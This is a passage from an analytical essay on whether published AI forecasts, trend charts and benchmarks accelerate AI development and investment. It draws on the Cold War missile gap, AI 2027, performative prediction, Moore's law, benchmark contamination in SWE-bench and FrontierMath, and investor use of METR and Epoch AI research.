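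The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 paper by the CIA official Howard Stoertz, shows how far the estimates of Soviet launchers fell. In February 1960 the agencies projected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that 10 to 25 were in operation, which was still somewhat high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual 1961 figures at four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

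Several groups had an interest in a high estimate of Soviet missiles. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large missile threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study released by the CIA. Officials leaked intelligence to opponents of President Eisenhower, who used it against him. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the missile gap was a prominent issue in the 1960 election campaign, and that he only later understood there had been two rival estimates. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, only a satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that Siberia did not hold large numbers of missiles.

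By then the United States had reacted. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. They also conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap was in America's favor.

Stoertz says in his CIA paper that the forecasts "contributed to" the crisis but "did not cause it". He blames the Soviet successes themselves and politicians' public comparisons of projected Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The agencies hadn't made those comparisons and had kept their estimates secret, but people on both sides of the argument used the conclusions anyway. Stoertz was defending his own employer, so his verdict deserves some suspicion. Still, Americans had seen Sputnik two months before the worst estimate appeared, and would have been alarmed even without that estimate.

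Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race as an example of too little information fueling a race. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles without proving that he had them, and the Americans built quickly because they thought they were behind. Credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The researchers use Sputnik to make the opposite point, that information can speed up a race. The Soviet Union turned out to be only slightly ahead, but its public demonstration led Eisenhower to hurry a satellite program that he had given low priority. The first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

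Someone running a forecasting organization should pay most attention to how the analysts came to publish bad numbers. They had little evidence about Soviet production and would have preferred to give no figures, but defense planners needed some. British intelligence estimated the ICBM program more accurately from much the same raw material, so the analysts' assumptions must have contributed to their errors, along with the shortage of facts. A timeline forecast is closer to their estimate of December 1957 than METR's chart is, and the people who ask for one may be as eager for a number as the defense planners were. METR's chart records what models did in tests, which makes it more like the satellite photographs of 1961.

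The correction also came too late to undo much. Bird and Bird say that the lower estimates gave the government a basis for buying weapons more rationally in 1962 and 1963, but Emery-Xu and colleagues count more than 1,000 American ICBMs by 1965. McNamara (1967), in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, said that the country's security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case". A planner who follows that rule will respond to the top of a forecast's range, even if the forecaster thinks a lower figure is more likely.

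### Two forecasts of an AI race

Two widely discussed forecasts describe a race between the United States and China to build AI. The first is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do the work of an AI researcher, was plausible by 2027. He argued that automated researchers could then quickly produce far more capable systems, which he expected to determine which country was militarily dominant. He urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from China and predicted that the US government would end up running the country's AGI project.

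In the models' terms, Aschenbrenner describes a race with high enmity and high decisiveness. He proposes widening the gap so that the United States can give up some of its lead to work on safety. The two-team calculation supports this if the gap does widen. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it may not, because racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If the United States sped up, China could do the same, and the result might be a close race at higher speed.

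The other forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that do more and more of its research. In an interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours says a big part of the story is China's theft of a powerful model from an American company, which makes the race between the two countries worse. The scenario has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox summarize as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. They also say millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

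Vance himself told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. The Times published their conversation, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), six days after Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He said that China might not pause, and that Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

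Critics of *AI 2027* see this answer as proof that the scenario backfired. They argue that its plot about Chinese spies overshadows its warning about safety, and that readers in government come away thinking that beating China and staying safe are the same thing. Defenders reply that the US government had treated China as a technological competitor for years before the scenario appeared, and that it is progress for a vice president to treat a pause as an open question. The interview can't settle this, because it doesn't show what Vance thought before he read the scenario or identify any decision he made differently afterward.

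A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* criticized both works, saying they "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is a story that helps to make itself true. If governments read that a race is coming and that the loser will be powerless, they may start preparing to win it, and the forecast would then come true partly because people believed it.

*AI 2027* anticipated this complaint. A footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, that the team was "emphatically" not doing this, and that they hoped the events they described wouldn't happen. This is a good answer to doubts about their intentions, but their story can still move a reader to race, even though they hoped to prevent that. They also chose the form on purpose. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo said that very few people were thinking about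 superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) through concrete stories. A concrete story about a race needs a rival and some idea of how far behind it is, and those details are the most likely to worry a government.

Their later work does make a recommendation. By September 2025 Kokotajlo was saying that AGI could arrive by 2029, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, AI companies would be transparent about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.)

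Judging by the race models, so much openness would be dangerous between bitter rivals with similar capabilities, but the rivals in those models can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when states can make their own restraint depend on what the other side does. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An inspector who can see both countries' data centers could make a slowdown possible, even though publishing the same data without an agreement might encourage them to race.

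The United States and China may not reach an agreement. *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the deal an absurd premise that discredits the whole scenario. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. According to Lawfare, he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The plan appeared fifteen months after *AI 2027*, and until then readers of the first scenario had to work out for themselves what to do about China.

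## Checking whether a published measure becomes a development target

Critics who say that *AI 2027* helps to bring about the race it describes are making a claim about cause and effect, and a short equation makes the claim easier to examine. It describes a self-affecting forecast, meaning one whose publication changes the outcome it predicts:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{forecast}$$

Here $a$ is the outcome without a published forecast, and $b$ is how strongly people respond to one. Suppose companies would build 10 gigawatts of data centers next year without a forecast, and each gigawatt in a published forecast leads them to build another 0.3. They would then build 13 gigawatts if the forecast were 10, and 13.9 if it were 13. The only forecast that would come true is $a/(1-b)$, or 10/0.7, which is about 14.3 gigawatts.

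A forecaster who publishes 14.3 will be exactly right, but no one will be able to tell from her record that 4.3 of those gigawatts exist because of her forecast. A forecast of 10 will also be exactly right if $b$ is zero. Accuracy therefore can't prove either an organization's claim that it only observes or its critics' claim that it influences the outcome.

The response can also be negative. If $b$ is −0.3, the forecast that comes true is 10/1.3, or about 7.7. METR hopes its warnings will work this way. Investors could respond to a chart with a positive $b$ and legislators with a negative one, and the outcome would reflect only the sum.

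*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of forecasts changing what they predict to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Their proof requires only that the outcome stays within limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

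Machine-learning researchers now study this as "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor can reduce its errors either by learning how the world works or by steering the world towards what it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that shape events and still pass strict tests of accuracy, but warns that such predictions aren't always desirable. Rewarding forecasters only for accuracy therefore doesn't protect a funder against forecasters who steer events towards their predictions.

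### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmaps

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that steered an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. Chips improved exponentially for far longer, and many people in the industry came to believe that the prediction was one of the reasons.

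Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that Moore's Law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* argues that the trend was not inevitable and that engineers kept it going because they had come to expect it.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Moore's companies, gives a more specific account. Intel could stay on the trend only if other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment it needed. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation. This may have worked because a shared schedule gives both chipmakers and their suppliers a reason to invest now. Without one,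 a company that makes chip-printing machines won't pay to develop the next generation if it expects its customers to be three years late, and the customers can't be on time without the machines.

But the forecast kept changing. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes a series of different laws, each fitted to its period. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to about two, using inside knowledge of unreleased products. The pace for memory chips turned out to be a doubling about every 26 months, and people later called that pace "Moore's law". When people revise a forecast to match the outcome, its accuracy is poor evidence that it caused the outcome. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around the 1975 version.

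Mollick gives more of the credit to Japanese competition. American companies were late with 64-kilobit memory chips because they had tried to introduce too many new techniques at once. Earlier, such a delay would have slowed the trend. This time, Japanese companies improved their existing designs, released their chips almost two years before most American firms, and took over the market. After that, any company that fell behind the usual pace expected to lose its customers, whether or not its managers knew about Moore's prediction.

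Other technologies have improved exponentially without a famous law. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examines 53 technologies and finds that their costs tend to fall exponentially, at different rates. So chips would probably have followed some exponential trend anyway, though the roadmaps may have made it steeper. Publishing a target in a roadmap also didn't guarantee that the industry would meet it. The international roadmap's targets for chip clock speed had to be made much more pessimistic in the 2007 edition.

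Moore's early forecasts probably had little effect, while the later roadmaps probably had some, because companies that depended on each other used them to coordinate. Nobody can say how much, since there was no comparable chip industry without roadmaps. METR's chart is closer to the early forecasts because it doesn't list what each supplier must deliver by when. Its resemblance to a roadmap would become worrying if chipmakers, power companies and laboratories began to schedule their work around it.

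### A benchmark can double as a training course

A transistor count is hard to fake, but benchmark scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that performative prediction differs from Goodhart's law because it concerns predictions that change reality.

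A benchmark could quite directly change what models can do, because it is nearly the same thing as an RL environment (a simulated task with automatic scoring, used to train AI by rewarding success). SWE-bench, for example, is a set of programming problems, each taken from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a change. A computer then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

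An evaluator runs a model on the benchmark once or a few times and records the percentage of problems it solves. A developer can use the same problems and tests to train a model, by having it attempt each problem many times and then adjusting it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The adjustment is the only step that evaluation doesn't already include.

METR's original suite had 170 tasks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had 50, which is enough for a measurement but very little for training. A developer can use a benchmark this small mainly to learn which skills to test, how to write the tasks, and how to score them by machine. The developer can then pay someone to produce thousands more tasks, and companies such as Mechanize sell environments of this kind.

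A critic of METR's chart argues that developers could train their models to do better on METR's task suite. During 2025 the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. METR has published descriptions of what its tasks involve, and most of those 14 are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering. A developer could commission similar exercises and train its model on them. If the model then solved one or two more of the 14 tasks, its time horizon would rise noticeably.

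The critic doesn't accuse any laboratory of doing this, and thinks laboratories probably have other reasons to train models on such work. This weakens the case that METR speeds up AI development, because a company that wants to sell a coding assistant will train it to code with or without a chart. There is still a good argument that the chart may overstate general progress, because it covers the skills that developers are working on hardest. In METR's defense, the trend began well before those 14 tasks mattered, and researchers have found similar exponential trends in other sets of tasks.

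Some organizations want developers to aim at their benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, offers prize money for solutions and says it wants to stimulate research towards artificial general intelligence. Acceleration would be a success for ARC Prize, so the only question about cause is whether the prizes speed up research. METR and the AI Security Institute make no such claim for their tests, so ARC Prize's motive isn't evidence that other benchmark makers share it.

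### Scores that rose for the wrong reasons

The best evidence of a benchmark failing comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts selected for OpenAI from the original SWE-bench in 2024. Developers quoted their scores on it with almost every major release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped quoting its own.

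OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that such a setting had been added to the software around that version. The model had evidently learned about the real fix during training, since the fixes are public and developers train on public code.

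To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies, for up to 15 turns per problem, to try to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. Such contamination can happen without any intent to cheat.

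OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and it is not known how much of that rise came from skill. OpenAI has an interest in which coding benchmark the industry uses, but its finding is more credible because it found contamination in its own model first. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

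Contamination may even delay powerful AI a little, if engineers spend months trying to raise a score that no longer means anything. But OpenAI's second audit supports the critics of benchmarks on one point, because it warns that flawed evaluations can affect "research priorities". If so, good benchmarks can presumably direct researchers toward useful work, which could speed up AI.

### FrontierMath's fast saturation

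FrontierMath Tier 4 looks like the clearest case of a good benchmark that developers went on to beat. Professional mathematicians wrote its original 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latter score as 98%. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best models.

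The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the later one is for a revised set of 43 problems. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure, so some of the rise probably came from the corrections. The intermediate records, both on the old set, were 13% for GPT-5 Pro and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

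Even so, most of the rise must be real. That doesn't show that the benchmark caused it, because scores on a fixed test can rise suddenly even when ability grows at a constant pace. Take the S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses, $\sigma(x)$, and suppose that $x$, a model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test, goes up by 0.5 every month. If $x$ is −3 when the test comes out, the score is 5%. Six months later $x$ is 0 and the score is 50%, and after a year $x$ is 3 and the score is 95%. A year before the launch, the score would have been about 0.01%. Ability grew at the same rate throughout, but anyone who looked only at this test would see almost no progress, then a year of rapid progress, then almost none again. Benchmark makers also try to write problems that current models can barely begin to solve, so they tend to launch just before the steep part of the curve.

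Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, can show whether progress as a whole changed pace. The best model scored 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The top score rose at nearly 16 points a year from August 2025 to September 2026, slightly above the trend, but two individual models are weak evidence of a change. The index shows no jump comparable to Tier 4's rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

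That counts against the idea that FrontierMath greatly sped up AI progress in general. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one confined to mathematics. It also can't show the combined effect of benchmarks, because developers had benchmarks to aim at throughout the period and the index is built from benchmark scores.

### Comparing published with unpublished tasks

A benchmark maker can learn much more by writing twice as many tasks as it needs, splitting them at random before launch, and publishing only one half. It then scores each new model on both halves and compares the gains. If scores rise on the published tasks but barely change on the unpublished ones, developers have trained on the test and most of the apparent progress isn't real. If both rise, the models have become better at that kind of task.

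FrontierMath allows a rough version of this check. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. The other 20 were a holdout set. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers GPT-5 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Solved, of 28 problems OpenAI could see | Solved, of 20 held-out problems |
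|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (either of two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |
| Gain | 14 points | 30 points |

The gain is smaller in the middle column, but it should be larger there if OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see. The gap went the other way on the easier Tiers 1–3, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. Since luck can explain a 30-point gap on a benchmark of this size, it could also hide a fairly large advantage from seeing the problems.

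GPT-6 Astra's score is more informative, because 97.6% of 43 problems means it failed only about one. If the corrected set still has a holdout of any size, Astra must have solved nearly all of it, and it can't have memorized those answers because OpenAI didn't have them. But it may have had other help, since models can search the web during these tests. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work.

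Even if a model's ability has really improved, the benchmark may not have caused the improvement. A laboratory that studied the published FrontierMath problems and paid for thousands of similar ones would improve on both the published and unpublished halves. So would a laboratory that had never heard of FrontierMath but was building better models for other reasons. To distinguish between these two cases, the benchmark maker needs a third set of equally hard tasks from a comparable field with no published benchmark.

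Suppose models start at 10% on all three sets. A year later they score 60% on the published tasks, 45% on the unpublished tasks of the same kind, and 35% in the comparison field. General progress accounts for roughly the 25 points that all three gained. The next 10 points, which the models gained on unpublished tasks but not in the comparison field, are the best estimate of real improvement that the benchmark attracted, so they are the relevant figure for acceleration. The last 15 appear only on the published tasks and come from learning the test, which matters to anyone relying on the score.

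The comparison would need far more than 20 tasks per set to detect an effect of 10 points. It would also need two fields that developers had equal commercial reasons to pursue, which is hard to arrange. Keeping tasks secret gets harder over time, because testing a model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. A benchmark maker that plans for these problems before launch could still measure the influence that its critics and defenders have so far had to guess at.

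## Tracing how trend data and forecasts reach investors

For a published trend to speed up AI through investors, several things have to happen. Investors have to notice the trend, and some have to expect more from AI as a result and put in money they would otherwise have used elsewhere. That money has to buy computing power that wouldn't have existed so soon, and a developer has to use it to build a more capable model at an earlier date. There is good evidence that investors read these publications and pay for more of them, but much less for every later step.

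### What investors read and buy

Sequoia Capital's essay extending METR's trend is the best first-hand document. It starts from AI agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, it reaches an eight-hour workday after four doublings, or 28 months, which fits the essay's date of 2028. The essay projects a full year's work by 2034. The firm then tells start-up founders to plan around the trend: "The ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one."

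METR is much more cautious about its own data. In a January 2026 note, METR called speculating about what a time horizon of months or years would mean "fraught". All the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require working with others. METR added that different reasonable ways of extending the trend could give quite different results. Sequoia Capital's essay includes none of these warnings.

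The firm had published an optimistic essay about reasoning models the year before, so it is hard to say whether the chart changed anyone's expectations there. An investor who is already convinced may use a chart mainly to convince others.

Some investors also pay for advice. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations in 2025 and 2026 for AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates, and research in 2025 on "RL scaling trends" for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. These trends show how much models improve as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning (RL). They matter to chipmakers' shareholders because developers will keep buying chips for RL only if the improvement continues.

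Clients can also keep Epoch AI's experts on a retainer and get answers within 24 hours. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* says that the service can include "AI market forecasts" and other support "to guide business decision-making". So the use of this work in investment decisions is no accident. Epoch AI says it charges at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidizing its clients. (It also works for laboratories and owns some AI shares, which raises separate questions about its independence.)

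These contracts are better evidence of use than a count of website visitors, but they don't show whether the advice favored buying or selling. Bridgewater, for example, could have learned that a trend was about to slow down and sold investments as a result.

### Epoch AI's model of the investment boom

Epoch AI has also published a model of how much the world might invest in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a three-part loop. Spending on chips, data centers and research raises "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and run more copies at once as "digital workers". These workers raise output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research.

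An imaginary planner controls all investment and tries to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. To see why the figure is so high, suppose automation would raise yearly output from 100 to 300. Reaching that point a year sooner gains 200, or two years of present output. A planner who is certain of the result and doesn't much mind waiting will give up a great deal today to get there a year sooner.

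The certainty comes from the model's assumptions that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, that AI can replace human labor without robots or other equipment, and, in the basic version, that the planner knows how everything will turn out. An optional extension relaxes the last assumption. In it, investors are uncertain how much automation a given amount of computing power will produce, and they revise their beliefs as results come in.

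In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI says the GATE model illustrates how "over a fifth" of yearly output could be reinvested in AI, even when nobody is sure how much can be automated. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the immediate jump to 20% as an example of the model's unrealistic predictions and advises readers not to treat the results as precise. An investor who read only the later report would see the number without that advice.

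The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and thought it well worth publishing. His main worry was that it uses a fixed number for how far people and AI complement each other, when that relationship will probably change as AI improves. He also questioned an optional setting in which society invests too little in AI research because some of the benefits go to others. He pointed out that the companies also ignore the risks they impose on everyone else, so slower development might be better for society. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode in which two economists discuss the model, concentrates on its default forecast for 2027. The episode puts that forecast at 23% growth in the world economy, against a recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI writes that its researchers had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how quickly it arrived in the model.

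GATE is a poor predictor of how much anyone will invest, but its treatment of uncertainty is relevant to the critics' charge. According to the paper, doubt about the returns is likely to hold investment back. If that is right, a trustworthy chart that removes some of the doubt will raise investment when the news is good and lower it when the news is bad. The model doesn't include published charts, so it can't currently be used to estimate these changes. A researcher could adapt it to compare investors who learn the trend early with those who learn it a year later, which would give a rough estimate of the effect under stated assumptions.

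### From forecast to hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner went from forecasting to raising money faster than anyone else in this field. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and launched a hedge fund of the same name at the same time. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who found the essay "provocative". Duncan invested his own money in the fund and became an adviser to it.

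This case has a forecast, a named reader and an investment, but the forecast may not have been decisive for every investor. Friedman reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021.

The fund had other ties to AI forecasting. Its research director, Carl Shulman, is a long-standing AI forecaster who gave Epoch AI $100,000 in 2023. Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a pilot benchmark in January 2025, about seven months after he launched the fund.

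Other investors began to follow Aschenbrenner. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, technology shares fell sharply. Duncan told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's fund bought, and a major technology fund reportedly held back from selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." This anecdote needs some caution because Duncan has a stake in Aschenbrenner's reputation, but The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) confirms that investors were studying the fund's quarterly filings for clues about the next big AI trade.

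Those filings showed large bets on what AI companies need. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's biggest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity, and that it also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The fund had reportedly gained 270% in 2026 by the end of May.

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, nearly collapsed in July. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026). When chip and data-center shares fell, its banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, another hedge fund firm, then bought most of the listed shares it held at more than 10% below their market value. Sen and Saini (2026) report that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80%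 for the year. In August the US securities regulator demanded information from banks about the fund's trading, though Parmar, Doherty and White note in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is its target. By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with new borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) values the remaining fund at more than $10 billion and estimates that about half of that is a stake in Anthropic.

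Much of this money did not reach AI development. When a fund buys CoreWeave shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them. CoreWeave benefits only if a higher share price later helps it raise money more cheaply. A private investment in new shares does pay for staff and equipment, and the fund made some private investments, including one in the chip start-up MatX. But its forced sales in July pushed down the share prices of companies that supply AI chips and data centers, which if anything made it harder for them to raise money.

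Some AI safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. They could be right, and so could his friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who told Goldman that backing the forecast with money was a way to earn a credible voice in finance.

### How many days the extra spending could buy

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta pay for a large share of the world's AI data centers. In spring 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). That is 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

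These two numbers are enough to convert any assumed influence on spending into days. If published trends raise spending by a fraction $x$ and it keeps growing by 77% a year, the whole spending path moves forward by

$$\text{days} = 365 \times \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln(1.77)}$$

| Assumed rise in spending due to published trends | Extra spending in 2026 | How far the spending path moves forward |
|---|---|---|
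| 0.1% | $0.7 billion | 0.6 days |
| 1% | $7 billion | 6 days |
| 10% | $73 billion | 61 days |

The results are small because spending rises by 1% about every six days anyway. Nobody knows the right percentage, so the table can't show that the effect is harmless. But it does show that a critic who thinks published trends have brought AI spending forward by two months must also think they are responsible for roughly $73 billion of it in 2026.

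An effect of 1% can't be detected in the spending figures, because routine changes are nearly as large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that between July and October, Meta added $5 billion to the low end of its plan, while Microsoft cut $5 billion from its own because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Each change is about 0.7% of the four companies' total.

There are two reasons to expect a low percentage. First, the four companies could have paid for nearly all of their spending as a group without outside investors. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to a Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Second, contracts with customers gave them a more direct reason to build than any trend chart. Google's cloud business had more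 than $460 billion of contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, almost double the figure a quarter earlier.

Shareholders have sometimes resisted the spending. Business Standard reports that Meta's shares fell by more than 6% in April after it raised its budget, while Alphabet's rose 6.6% after it did the same. Alphabet could point to rapid growth in cloud sales, but Meta had less to show for its spending. After the companies reported record spending in the autumn, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report. These investors seem to care more about sales than time horizons.

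Outside money is becoming more important, though. Finance.ua also reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and that Alphabet and Meta planned to sell a combined $180 billion of securities. Developers such as Anthropic have always depended on outside investors, and the table omits their fundraising. A published trend could have more influence on people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares than on Amazon's finance department.

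Even if the spending path moved forward by six days, AI capability would probably move by less. When suppliers are already late, extra money may only raise the price of chips, and rising component prices were one reason for Meta's bigger budget. Some of the spending serves existing customers or has nothing to do with AI. Better models also depend on algorithms, data and skilled researchers, and finishing a building sooner doesn't make these available sooner. The table's figures also hold only if the rise in spending lasts. If companies are only placing some of next year's orders early, the lead disappears the next year. Developers who use up the easy improvements sooner may also progress more slowly afterward, an effect called clawback.

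### Results that should have discouraged investors

METR and Epoch AI also publish findings that are bad news for people who own AI shares. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers who worked on major open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result gave investors who expected AI to make programmers faster immediately a reason to reconsider.

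The follow-up's results were less clear. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to the blogger Dubach. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI may well help most on those tasks, in which case the results understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. In February 2026 METR said that AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6% and finds estimates from 5%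 to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

The original 19% is therefore out of date for current tools, but it was METR's main published result on the subject for about seven months. The four companies' spending kept climbing, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was 93% higher than a year before. If a discouraging result from METR had no visible effect on spending, an encouraging one is less likely to have had a large effect. However, investors may notice only the results they like. Sequoia Capital's essay is consistent with this, since it doesn't mention the trial.

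Epoch AI has also studied what might stop AI from growing, which could have discouraged investors. Its report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and looked for bottlenecks. It concluded that each one could probably be overcome. This conclusion is reassuring for anyone deciding whether to finance a data center that will take years to earn back its cost. A more pessimistic conclusion might also have attracted money, since investors who expect an electricity shortage can buy into power companies, as Aschenbrenner's fund did. Epoch AI itself says that its work on bottlenecks and the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI may help advance the state of the art in AI.

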